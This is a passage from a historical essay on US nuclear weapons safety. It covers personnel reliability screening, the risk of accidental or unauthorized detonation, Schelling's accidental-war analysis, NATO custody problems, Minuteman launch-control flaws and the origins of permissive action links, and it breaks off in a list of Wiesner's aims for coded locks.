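The Defense Department later screened and monitored nuclear personnel through its Personnel Reliability Program. The department checked candidates' backgrounds, reviewed their medical and personnel files, and interviewed them about the program. Commanders could then remove anyone whose conduct or health raised doubts. Abrams obtained the yearly totals for 1975 to 1990, and the table shows the totals for six of those years.

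| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years the services removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of them, mental, physical or character traits for 20 per cent, and courts martial, civil convictions or contempt for authority for 16 per cent. Poor attitude made up 15 per cent, and alcohol and negligence most of the rest. Abrams notes that the share of removals for psychiatric or behavioural problems rose from about 24 per cent in 1975 to 27 per cent in 1990. But total removals fell faster than the number of people in the programme, so the rate of removal for these problems fell from about 10 to about 8 per 1,000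 people.

These figures support Aronson's basic concern. Year after year, people who had passed the initial screening turned out to be unfit, or became so. The figures are a much weaker guide to how many were dangerous, because the removal rate also depends on the rules and on how carefully commanders look. The services adopted a "zero tolerance" drug policy in 1981 and widely used urine tests. Abrams considers this the main reason removals later fell. He also examines whether monitoring had become lax, but finds no evidence that it had.

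Commanders had a reason to avoid looking for unreliable men. In his 1986 paper Abrams describes an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site who for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection programme, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements for certified men. He enforced the drug rules only after some of his soldiers had been arrested. The conflict between safety and readiness therefore affects staffing as well as switches, because removing an unreliable man makes a unit safer but leaves it short of a trained one.

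Abrams concludes from the 1990 total that there were on average at least 1,900 unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time. This confuses the number removed over a year with the number present on a given day. If each had been unreliable for a month before removal, about 160 would have been on duty on an average day. The average reaches 1,900 only if each went undetected for a full year. Unstable people who were never detected would raise the average, but those removed for a poor attitude may not have been unstable.

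A screening programme may remove many people but find very few dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 people in a force of 100,000 would misuse a weapon if they could, and that the programme catches 90 per cent of them but also removes 5 per cent of everyone else. It would remove 90 dangerous people and 4,995 harmless ones, and miss ten dangerous people. If only ten people in the force were dangerous, it would still remove about 5,000 people in total. Both totals are close to the actual number removed each year in the late 1970s.

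### Four cases at one submarine base

The Bangor submarine base in Washington state had about 1,024 certified people and 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams recounts that between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men linked to the base killed themselves or other people. An 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. A missile technician from the submarine *Alaska* suffocated an elderly couple in their home. A commander who had led a submarine group at Bangor, and by then headed a reserve unit in Oregon, stabbed two people to death. Another technician, from the *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself.

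None of the four is known to have tried to use a nuclear weapon, and a cluster at one base can be due to chance. The cases are more informative about monitoring. The Marine had talked of suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. He would have lost his certification if anyone had reported him, but nobody did. The *Michigan* technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin, but his superiors learned none of this. Recent reviews had found no problem with any of the four.

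Both technicians were in the category the Navy calls "critical", meaning people who could launch a weapon by acting with others. The two-person rule mattered for men like these because screening had failed to identify them. The shootings also show the rule's weakness, since a man willing to kill his crewmates may not need their consent for every step.

Abrams listed improvements that the services had still not made by 1991, including having a physician examine every candidate, telling the physician what the candidate's job would be, and using standard psychological tests. These steps would probably have identified some unsuitable candidates, but the 1963 Navy study suggests that testing before assignment would have missed others.

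RAND returned to the missile crews half a century after Aronson's work. According to the Council for Livable World's *What We're Reading Now* (2013), the Associated Press reported on 20 November 2013 that an unpublished RAND study had found serious behavioural problems in the intercontinental missile force. The Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force* mentions burnout among launch officers and higher rates of courts martial. In April 2013, the Air Force found 19 missile crew members at Minot in North Dakota temporarily unfit for duty and gave them weeks of retraining. Burnout seems more likely to cause careless mistakes than deliberate misuse, so these findings are at least as relevant to accidents as to Aronson's question.

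### From a removal rate to the chance of a detonation

To turn personnel figures into a risk, an analyst would have to multiply four quantities:

people with access × share who become disturbed in a year × share of those who try to set off a weapon × share of attempts that succeed

Medical and removal records help with the first two. Among 100,000 people, a psychosis rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 300 people a year. If 1 in 1,000 of these made an attempt and 1 attempt in 100 succeeded, the country should expect an unauthorized detonation about once in 330 years. If 1 in 10,000 made an attempt and 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded, it should expect one about every 330,000 years. Both estimates use the same psychiatric data, so better data of that kind would not show which is closer to the truth.

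Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but this narrows the range of possible rates only a little. Although the programme accumulated more than 1.6 million person-years of certified service from 1975 to 1990, the same arithmetic that applies to accidents applies here. Sixteen years without an unauthorized detonation rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one every five years. Ron Schouten, in an essay for the Nautilus Institute on nuclear command and control, writes that people have drawn comfort from a belief, "justifiable or not", that the probability of an adverse nuclear event is low.

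The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. Screening that removes half of the people who would become disturbed halves this part of the risk. A lock that defeats 99 attempts in 100 cuts it a hundredfold and also works against saboteurs whom no psychiatrist would have picked out. The same is true of a reliable partner.

Screening also offers the least protection when the danger may be greatest. By 1991 the rules described the reliability programme as a peacetime one whose procedures might be impractical in wartime. Abrams points out that in a war or a crisis, people who had not been screened or monitored might take control of nuclear weapons. The crews would also be short of sleep and handling more weapons than usual. A lock or a sensing switch inside the weapon would work the same way whoever was on duty.

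## What one accidental explosion might set off: RAND's 1959 study and the debate on accidental war

In 1959 Iklé followed his study of the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion with a RAND memorandum on the consequences, *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage*. It covers both a weapon that explodes by accident and one that an enemy sets off to look like an accident, so that the world would blame the United States. Iklé examined the problems that either event could create for American policy, military reactions and public information.

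Earlier analysts had treated sabotage as one more way for a weapon to go off. An enemy who staged an accident would mainly want the Americans to take the blame. If a bomb exploded at an American base abroad, for instance, the host country might close the base, and Washington could hardly retaliate without knowing who was responsible. The Soviet Union was already using forgery to spread alarm. According to a review of Schlosser's book in the London Review of Books, in 1958 it circulated a fake Pentagon report that 67.3 per cent of US Air Force personnel were "psychoneurotic". (RAND's own estimate that year was that ten or twenty of the airmen who worked with nuclear weapons would have a severe mental breakdown annually.) Because planting a bomb is far riskier than forging a document, a staged accident was probably much less likely than a real one.

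### One explosion, several explanations

After a single explosion, officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident, sabotage or the start of a Soviet attack. The blast would have destroyed the weapon and killed the people who last handled it. Radioactive debris can reveal what kind of bomb went off, but collecting and analysing it takes far longer than a commander who fears an attack would want to wait.

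The number of explosions would be the best early clue. An attacker who hoped to prevent retaliation would have to hit many bomber bases almost at once, so a lone explosion would point to an accident or sabotage. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) mentioned a new "bomb-alarm" system that would report nuclear explosions in the United States the instant they occurred. Such a system could show SAC within seconds that only one bomb had gone off, but not who was responsible or whether more would follow.

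Commanders' reactions would also depend on where the bomb exploded. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) show that by 1960 secret presidential instructions allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack had killed the President or left him missing. An accidental explosion in or near Washington could have cut off the President just as a Soviet strike would. Eisenhower approved the instructions despite his fear that an officer might do "something foolish down the chain of command".

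### The official assurance of February 1958

The government had already made its public position harder to defend with a joint statement from the Defense Department and the AEC on 14 February 1958, a few weeks after newspapers reported that several crashed Air Force planes had been carrying nuclear weapons. The Press' *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap* (1958), a New Zealand newspaper's dispatch from Washington, quotes much of the statement. The agencies admitted that a plane crash or a bad train wreck could set off a weapon's conventional explosive and scatter poisonous nuclear material as dust. They thought it unlikely that anyone would inhale a dangerous amount, and said that trained teams were ready to clean up. But they called the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion "so remote as to be negligible".

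Their evidence was that the services had moved weapons in many kinds of vehicles for twelve years, with a few accidents and no nuclear explosion. But most of that experience was with capsule weapons, and sealed-pit weapons had been in regular production for only about a year. Four months earlier, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst had found that Sandia's estimates for most weapons outside storage exceeded the limits derived from natural disasters. The agencies may still have been right, since a very small risk can exceed a strict limit, but they gave the public no figure by which to judge the word "negligible".

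They also kept secret a serious accident that had happened about two weeks before the statement. A B-47 bomber caught fire at the Sidi Slimane air base in Morocco with a ten-megaton hydrogen bomb aboard. The capsule was on the plane but not in the bomb. The fire melted the aircraft and the weapon together and spread plutonium over the emergency crews and the surrounding area. According to the London Review of Books, the only outsider the Pentagon told was the king of Morocco.

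In March a bomb was accidentally released near Florence, South Carolina. It had no capsule, but its conventional explosive left a crater 35 feet deep in a family's back yard. The February statement had warned that an accident could cause a conventional explosion, so the London Review of Books reviewer is unfair to write that the Pentagon had led Americans to believe such things could not happen.

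The part about nuclear explosions could have caused more trouble. If one had happened, the US government would have needed the Soviet Union, US allies and the American public to believe at once that it was an accident, after telling them that such an accident was practically impossible. Anyone who had believed the assurance would have had reason to suspect sabotage or an attack. The 1957 analyst had predicted that the public would blame the military and the scientists, and an earlier promise of safety would have made people angrier.

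The Department of Defense still does not normally confirm or deny that nuclear weapons are at a particular place. But after an accident in the United States, its policy now requires the commander in charge to confirm their presence if this protects the public or prevents widespread alarm.

### Accidents and decisions

Schelling, by then at Harvard, thought that novelists had explained more clearly than analysts how an accident could lead to war. He particularly admired *Red Alert*, a thriller in which an Air Force general tries to force his country into a war with the Soviet Union. In his view, most accounts described the accident and skipped what came next. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." He argued that an accident or false alarm matters because it can frighten someone into attacking, so governments should try to constrain the decision to attack as well as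 prevent the accident.

Deterrence normally works by making war look worse than peace. In a crisis, a leader may believe that peace is no longer available, and may compare a war he starts with a war that the enemy starts. Schelling made the argument in words, but a simple inequality expresses it. Let *F* be the loss a country expects if it strikes first, *S* the loss if it waits and the enemy strikes first, and *q* the probability that the enemy is about to strike. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first looks better when

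*q* > *F* / *S*

The table gives three invented examples.

| Deaths if the country strikes first | Deaths if it waits and the enemy strikes | How likely an attack must seem before striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 million | over 10% |
| 50 million | 100 million | over 50% |
| 95 million | 100 million | over 95% |

An ambiguous radar signal might raise *q* to 20 per cent for a few minutes. A leader whose forces could not survive a surprise attack might then strike, because going first would save so much, while one who gained little by going first could wait for better evidence. Schelling found it hard to imagine how an accident or a momentary panic could start a full-scale war if there were no advantage in striking an hour sooner.

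Each side also has to guess the other's thinking. If Soviet leaders believe that the Americans will strike at the first alarm, an American false alarm becomes dangerous to the Soviets as well, and their own estimate of *q* rises. American forces that could survive an attack would therefore allow the President to wait, and Soviet leaders, knowing this, could wait too.

The inequality also explains what Schelling called a dilemma. Many weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate are also suited to a surprise attack. They raise the enemy's *F*, which discourages him from striking first, but they also raise his *S*, which gives him a reason not to wait.

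### Forces that can wait

Schelling distinguished two ways to protect a force from surprise attack. Radar and satellites can give enough warning to launch it before enemy weapons arrive, or the services can put missiles underground, on submarines or on the move, or keep bombers in the air, so that many survive even without warning. If the force depends on warning, the President must choose whenever an alarm sounds between launching, which may start a war by mistake, and waiting, which may lose the force. General Power's 1957 proposal for an "essentially automatic" response would have settled that choice in advance in favour of launching.

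Airborne alert shows how safety against accidents and safety against accidental war can conflict. Critics had said that flying loaded bombers around the clock made accidents more likely, and Schelling was willing to assume they were right. According to a 1958 RAND study reported by Perkins (2014) in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"*, a B-52 crashed about once in every 20,000 flight hours, and SAC should expect about twelve crashes a year. Those figures imply 240,000 flight hours a year, or about 27 bombers in the air at any moment. Schelling answered that with part of the force safely airborne, nobody had to react hastily to doubtful evidence of an attack.

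Two false alarms soon tested Schelling's argument. In October 1960 the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive missile attack from Siberia, with an estimated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The Canadian vice commander of the North American air defence command asked where Khrushchev was. He was in New York, which made an attack unlikely, and the radar had in fact detected the rising moon. As Schelling had said, a war would still have required a decision, but an officer's good sense influenced that decision more than the strength of the American forces did.

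On 24 November 1961 a faulty switch cut SAC's contact with Thule, and SAC put its forces on alert worldwide. According to a *New York Times* report that Goldstein and Miller reprinted in the New Left Review, it seemed for four minutes that the United States might be under attack. Power did not alert the President because he suspected a signal failure. Perkins adds that the order was withdrawn after B-52s on airborne alert near Thule reported no sign of an attack. This is good evidence for Schelling, since the bombers' report let everyone else stand down.

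B-52 patrols over the Thule radar had helped to resolve a false alarm in 1961. In January 1968 a B-52 on one of these patrols caught fire and crashed with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over three square miles, and SAC ended airborne alert.

Forces that can wait before responding therefore solve only part of the problem. Patient leaders can keep a false alarm from doing harm, but an accidental nuclear explosion would kill people nearby whatever leaders decided. Flying weapons or spreading them over more sites also creates more chances for an accident. Schelling saw a conflict between having fewer weapons to reduce accidents and having enough secure weapons for leaders to stay calm. He noted that money could buy better communications and protection against malfunction and mischief, but he did not discuss the weapons' switches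 or locks.

Patience among leaders in Washington also does not protect against a crew that acts on its own. *Red Alert* is about this danger. A general or a bomber crew might make the "decision" that starts a war, so the locks and two-person controls that RAND had recommended in 1958 were still necessary.

### After the accident

Schelling also considered what the two governments could do in the hours after an accident. The United States could tell the Soviet Union that an accident had happened, ask it to sit still, and show that American forces were not preparing to attack. This might alarm Soviet leaders less than leaving them to guess. Secretary of State Christian Herter had suggested in February 1960 that observers might help verify during a crisis that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling thought the use of observers worth preparing for, but warned that they could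 also help an enemy find targets or learn when weapons were out of action.

Standing down from an alert might be as difficult as staying calm after an explosion. If both sides went on full alert, each would be harder to attack but better placed to attack the other, so neither would want to relax first. The alert would also make further accidents and false alarms more likely. Schelling proposed that governments plan in advance how to stand down together, step by step, and have inspectors ready whom each side could invite to confirm it was doing so.

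If war began anyway, he wanted commanders to be able to limit and end it. A country that suspected the war had started by mistake would be less interested in revenge and more interested in stopping it. But under the first joint American war plan, completed the same year, 1960, a confirmed Soviet attack would trigger a strike with 3,423 warheads that nobody could alter, slow or stop, according to the London Review of Books. Kennedy's advisers wanted more flexible plans, partly because this one appalled them.

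Officials were still arguing about waiting in 1975. Iklé, by then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the National Security Council that launching missiles on warning was "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, suggested that better command arrangements could ensure that nobody launched without the President's authority, but this would not help a President who received a false warning. Kissinger and Pentagon officials also preferred to leave Moscow uncertain about American policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational", according to minutes published by the National Security Archive. Such uncertainty might deter a carefully planned attack, but by Schelling's reasoning it would also make a frightened Soviet leader less willing to wait.

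### The outside critics

Some writers thought that no posture could remove the danger. Oskar Morgenstern, a Princeton economist who advised the Pentagon, expected an accidental nuclear explosion some day because "the laws of probability virtually guarantee such an accident", as Schlosser quotes him. Whether they do depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. But if engineers halved the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance would never reach 2 per cent.

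In 1960 the Mershon Center at Ohio State University produced a report on accidental war that cited many examples. It came out in 1962 as the book *Accidental War: Some Dangers in the 1960's*, with an introduction by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell used the report the following year in an exchange with John Fischer, the editor of *Harper's Magazine*, who had accused him of being misinformed about fallible radar and short warning times. Perkins thinks that what Schlosser later found in declassified files wholly justifies Russell's warnings. The files support Russell on how often equipment failed and alarms proved false, but they are much weaker evidence about how close any of these events came to war.

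Goldstein and Miller wrote in the New Left Review in 1962 that there were "no experts on Accidental War," only people who read the newspapers and RAND's reports with more or less imagination. They argued that deterrence could last only if the services kept almost perfect control over a growing arsenal for decades, and that no control system could anticipate every kind of human behaviour. Governments had once had weeks to negotiate and mobilize before a war, but would now have less than fifteen minutes.

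Like Schelling, Goldstein and Miller expected human judgement, more than defective weapons, to start an accidental war. Schelling wanted to make deterrence calmer by spending more on secure forces, but Goldstein and Miller doubted that the armed services could make it safe enough to rely on.

Their reasoning about numbers was weaker. They said nobody could quantify the probability of an accidental war, yet expected it to grow in the same geometric progression as the number of weapons. More weapons mean more accidents if each stays equally dangerous. But the chance that an accident would lead to war also depends on whether leaders feel able to wait before responding, and some additional weapons, such as missiles on submarines, might make waiting easier. They also expected each nuclear power to have 40,000 missiles, satellites, submarines and bombers soon, more than the number of warheads in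 the American stockpile at its peak.

Such mistakes were partly due to secrecy. Goldstein and Miller thought it obviously impossible to fit every weapon with a mechanism that would immobilize it until it was needed. The year before, the weapons laboratories had recommended coded switches for weapons on alert, but outsiders could not read the report.

The analysts could reply that experts did exist. Engineers at Sandia and officers at Kirtland had spent years examining individual weapons, and RAND had used classified accident files. Analysts also published their reasoning. *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the academic journal *Daedalus*, included an article by Herman Kahn of RAND on the hazards of the arms race. The Air Force Association's magazine reprinted Schelling's article for its military readers, and *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, treated accidental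 war as a main subject of the debate on deterrence.

This answers only half of the complaint, because an outsider could check Schelling's logic but not how often weapons caught fire or fell from aircraft. Goldstein and Miller knew of some 50 weapons failures, while a Sandia study later counted at least 1,200 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968. Schlosser obtained a 245-page Pentagon list of accidents and incidents from 1957 to 1967 that the government had kept even from some of its own nuclear safety experts.

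A different reply was that leaders were too cautious to stumble into war. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND paper on which Iklé commented, Bernard Brodie held that accidental war was possible but less probable than some supposed. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had been reluctant to push too hard over Berlin and had backed down quickly over Cuba in 1962. This caution is good evidence that Soviet leaders would not gamble on a war they could avoid. It is less reassuring about a false alarm, because a leader who dreads war may strike first if he thinks one has already begun. Both governments had days to think during the Cuban crisis, but a radar warning of a missile attack would have left them minutes.

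## Weapons in allied and distant hands: the inspections of 1959 to 1961 and the coded lock

Schelling held that decisions cause wars, and officially only the President could decide to use a nuclear weapon. But three separate inquiries between 1959 and 1961 found that other people could have fired one. Members of Congress inspected American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, Daniel Ellsberg of RAND interviewed commanders in the Pacific, and John Rubel of the Pentagon questioned the launch controls of the new Minuteman missile. The European inspections led most directly to the coded lock. Iklé had proposed such a lock in 1958, and Sandia already had a suitable switch.

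### The Joint Committee's tour of NATO bases

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, supervised the nuclear weapons programme for Congress. In 1960 it was worried about the custody of American warheads in NATO. Allied forces flew aircraft and operated missiles that would carry these warheads, but the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the United States to hand them over in peacetime. American custodians were supposed to keep the warheads until the President released them. This was easy with a bomb in a bunker but much harder with aircraft on quick-reaction alert, which stood by the runway with the bomb already attached and an allied pilot nearby.

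Five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Chet Holifield of California, visited more than fifteen sites in eight countries in November and December 1960. Harold Agnew, who led a weapons division at Los Alamos, went as scientific adviser. According to Schlosser, Agnew found fighter-bombers at one base with German markings and American nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission, but the soldier had been given no instructions for that.

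Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session in September 1962 that friendly nations had custody of the weapons for all practical purposes and that the Americans had "just a token custody", according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. He feared sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army might seize the weapons. At one base he had found that the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

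The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent President Kennedy its members' findings on 15 February, less than a month after he took office. In the covering letter, Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and said some of the members' suggestions could make the weapons much safer against accidents and unauthorized use.

The members wanted new ways to arm and disarm weapons, so that possession alone would not be enough to use one. They also proposed at least two American guards for any weapon in transit, a separate American communications network, and American vehicles and equipment for evacuating or destroying warheads in an emergency. They thought accidents were becoming more likely and wanted more people trained to handle them. They considered the Jupiter missile site they saw in Italy vulnerable, and opposed building sites for fifteen more Jupiters in Turkey. If the allies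 were to share possession of the weapons, the members wanted Congress to debate and decide publicly whether to amend the Atomic Energy Act, instead of letting the services work around it.

A later inspection supports Holifield and his colleagues, although they had reason to look for lax custody. They had been fighting the Eisenhower administration over custody since January 1960, when it proposed to put American warheads on British interceptors. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a survey of allied bases made that April, found that the American custodians at Air Force sites had to account for the weapons but were not really guarding them, because they did not control who entered the fenced areas where the weapons stood. Allied personnel even helped to enforce the two-person rule on the Americans. By September, Holifield could tell Lemnitzer that a more recent inspection had found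 great improvement.

Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces while his officials studied the problem. The *NSAM List*, a register of presidential national security memoranda, includes one he issued on 6 April 1961 about securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. The pause lasted about a year. According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials told Holifield and other senior committee members on 1 May that Kennedy had recently decided to resume sending weapons.

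### Delegated authority in the Pacific

In 1959 RAND lent Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, to an Office of Naval Research study for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of American forces in the Pacific. He was to examine command and control, meaning how an order to use nuclear weapons would reach the units that held them, and what those units would do if it never arrived. He gave his account in a memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017).

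Officers in the Pacific told him that Eisenhower had given Felt written authority to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if he lost contact with Washington. They also said that Felt had passed similar authority to some of his subordinates, because he too might be out of contact. Atmospheric conditions regularly cut radio links across the Pacific, often for part of a day.

If both accounts are right, the condition for using the authority was partly met on most days. Suppose a commander's link was down for two hours a day. A false alarm at a random moment would then have a 1 in 12 chance of arriving when he could not check it with his superiors. A crisis would raise that chance, since heavy traffic, jamming or an accident could also cut the link.

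Ellsberg's most worrying conversation was at Kunsan, a small airfield in South Korea where fighter-bombers stood on alert with hydrogen bombs. The major in charge said he would launch his planes if he thought they were in danger. They were supposed to circle at a rendezvous point and return unless they were ordered to attack. When Ellsberg pressed him, the major was not certain that they would all come back. Ellsberg imagined a plane crashing on take-off and its bomb exploding. The pilots already in the air would see a nuclear explosion behind them, hear nothing from their base, and might reasonably conclude that the war had begun.

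Eisenhower's secret instructions to senior commanders, since declassified, support what the officers told Ellsberg about him. On 30 January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new President that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. The instructions were meant for an attack, however, a narrower condition than the loss of contact the officers described.

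The accounts of Felt's delegation to his subordinates and of the conversation at Kunsan come largely from Ellsberg's memoir, published more than fifty years later. Ellsberg had copied his nuclear papers, intending to release them, but his brother hid the copies at a rubbish dump and a tropical storm scattered them. The Kunsan story is plausible, since General Power had wanted similar freedom for SAC in 1957. But it rests on the major's guess about what his pilots would do, and he may have been exaggerating for a civilian visitor.

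### Fifty missiles at a time

The danger in Europe and the Pacific came from people who were close to a weapon and far from the President, but with Minuteman it came mainly from the way the launch controls were wired. Minuteman used solid fuel, so it could sit in an unattended underground silo for months and still launch within a minute or two. The Air Force planned to deploy 600 missiles in squadrons of 50. Five underground control centres ran each squadron through buried cables, and launch commands from two of them would fire all 50 missiles.

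Rubel, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, sent the Air Force a memorandum about Minuteman on 2 November 1960. In his memoir, *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), he recalled being appalled that a squadron could launch only all fifty of its missiles or none, and that nobody could stop the launch sequence once it started. A President who wanted to destroy one target would have to destroy fifty. A fault or a conspiracy that could launch one missile would also launch the other forty-nine.

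Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, sent the Air Force memoranda on the subject in April and July. The Air Force then appointed a committee of scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, who later ran NASA. Its findings are in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), finished on 27 September.

Fletcher's committee distrusted the extremely small limits that the designers had set on the probability of an unintended launch. For one component the limit seems to have been 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The committee thought it far more likely that the engineers had failed to think of the worst way the system could go wrong, so probabilities this small had "very little meaning". It added that the only adequate safety test would be the deployed force itself, 600 missiles standing ready in the northern United States.

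The committee was particularly worried about the electromechanical decoder in each silo, a wheel that advanced step by step as it received the right electrical pulses and returned to the start after a wrong one. There were 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, possible sequences, and the decoder could try one roughly every tenth of a second. The committee calculated that a random electrical signal would probably produce the right sequence within about fifteen hours. This is correct, since the decoder would make about 540,000 attempts in that time, with about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

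A stray signal would also have to supply a good deal of current, and other safeguards might stop it. The committee wanted the Western Electric Company, which was studying possible failures for the Air Force, to test the idea. But a hardware fault could go unnoticed for a month, much longer than fifteen hours. The committee proposed making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong attempt, which would raise the average time to a random success from about seven hours to about six months. Even then, a month-long fault would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding the code, so it made sense that the committee also wanted the launch crews to be able to monitor the wheel's position at all times.

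People could defeat the controls too. The U.S. Air Force committee found that a single technician doing maintenance in a silo could reach the decoder and learn the launch codes. Given enough time, he could generate two launch commands and fire the whole squadron. Also, if one centre ordered a launch and another cancelled it, the missiles stayed primed, and one further launch command from a different centre would fire them. The officers would by then be frightened and expecting a real order, and the committee wrote that "a psychotic can now act effectively."

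The committee doubted that the two-person rule was enough for a system that could fire fifty missiles at once, and suggested requiring more than two people. It also doubted that people in similar surroundings act independently. It had no systematic data on this but pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It recommended a simple barrier between the two officers in a control centre so that they could not see each other during a launch.

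The committee thought the best protection would be to station one or two officers beside each silo with a switch that cut power to the missile's igniter and the silo door. They would close the switch, restoring power, only after receiving the order themselves. The Air Force's missile division replied that this would double the operating cost over five years, that the officers would need a shelter as strong as the silo, and that engineers would relax other precautions if they knew a man was there. The committee accepted the first two objections as serious but thought training could deal with the third.

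The committee settled for a compromise called the launch enable system. Officers in each control centre would have a separate switch for their own ten missiles, connected through a different network from the one that carried the launch command. A false launch signal could not ignite a missile unless they had turned this switch. As a by-product, each centre could hold back its missiles while others fired, so the squadron no longer had to launch all its missiles together. The committee admitted that the switch would be in the same room as the launch controls, which made it a less independent check than an officer at the silo would have been.

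The switch was also "fail-enabled". The committee's comparison of launch options indicates that if an attack destroyed four of the five centres, their forty missiles would be free to launch and the last centre could withhold only its own ten. The designers chose to let the missiles fire if the control was lost. This made sense in a war, but in peacetime it meant that safety depended on the connection staying intact.

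Cost was a smaller obstacle than time. SAC was supposed to have its first missile in July 1962, and a major change could take two years to get through testing. The committee thought all its safety features could have been added two or three years earlier if the Pentagon and the President's scientific advisers had taken part in the design reviews. It also found the Defense Department's 1960 safety directive inadequate for such a system. A special study 90 days before deployment could still correct a crew's procedures, but it came too late for equipment changes, which needed about three years' notice.

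The division agreed to monitor the decoder wheels starting with the second group of missiles, and to add the monitoring equipment to the first group. Engineers were already arranging for the codes in a silo to be erased automatically if someone opened the equipment. By December 1961 SAC was complaining to the Air Force's missile developers about the effect of the Fletcher changes on the programme, so the Air Force was evidently taking the changes seriously. Minuteman crews could later launch missiles selectively.

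The committee had warned that the period between the first missile and the fiftieth would be extremely dangerous, because several of the safety rules worked only with a complete squadron. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force rushed the first Minutemen in Montana on to alert before all the normal safeguards were in place. Scott Sagan describes the improvisation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

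Fletcher's committee also suspected that the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles had similar problems. A safety review of a later model, described by Stevens and the National Security Archive, found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a launch by tampering with the shielding around sensitive circuits. An AEC official considered the Navy's proposed remedy insufficient, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet.

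### A switch that opens to a number

A permissive action link is a coded switch in a nuclear weapon's arming circuit. While it is locked, the normal arming signals cannot get through. Entering the correct code closes the switch, but the crew must still arm and fire the weapon in the usual way. With the first model, a crew attached a portable control unit and entered the code on the ground, before the aircraft or missile left.

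Sandia had developed the switch to protect atomic demolition munitions, not to control allies. Soldiers carry these munitions to a bridge or a mountain pass and leave them there. Because nobody launches or drops them, an environmental sensing device is no use in them. Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented an electromechanical switch that responded to a series of pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens explains that the series would act as an artificial "environment", a signal unlikely to occur by chance. It was a code only in this loose sense, and nobody designed it to withstand a codebreaker.

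Two other Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Donald Cotter, described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. Agnew realized on the European tour that the switch, which was built to recognize a signal, could also keep a weapon unusable until someone in authority supplied the number. Agnew, Cotter and John Foster of Livermore then suggested ways to implement the idea in hardware.

The lock is hard to trace to a single study. Iklé had the idea first, but the engineers had the right device, developed for a different purpose, and the Joint Committee supplied the political demand. Without the tour, the switch might have gone only into demolition charges for some years.

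Three official groups studied the proposal between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. Marvin Stern of the Pentagon's research office chaired the first, and Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, chaired the second. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, AFSWP's successor, ran the third. According to Stevens, some of the groups recommended no new hardware because their members believed that guards and other security measures were enough. The State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) supported a proposal on custody and control by a "Dr. Sterns", probably Marvin Stern.

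The services also disliked the device's first name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive", which sounds less like an order. Stevens considered the change subtle but critical because civilian and military officials were arguing bitterly about control. Sandia's engineers meanwhile carried a working demonstration set weighing about 25 pounds to Washington as hand luggage.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

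Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would cost to put locks on the weapons in Europe. Wiesner answered in a memorandum on 29 May 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both this memorandum and Kennedy's decision of 6 June, National Security Action Memorandum 160.

Wiesner began with what a lock was supposed to achieve. He listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

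1. Stop a disturbed individual from using a weapon.
2. Satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle.
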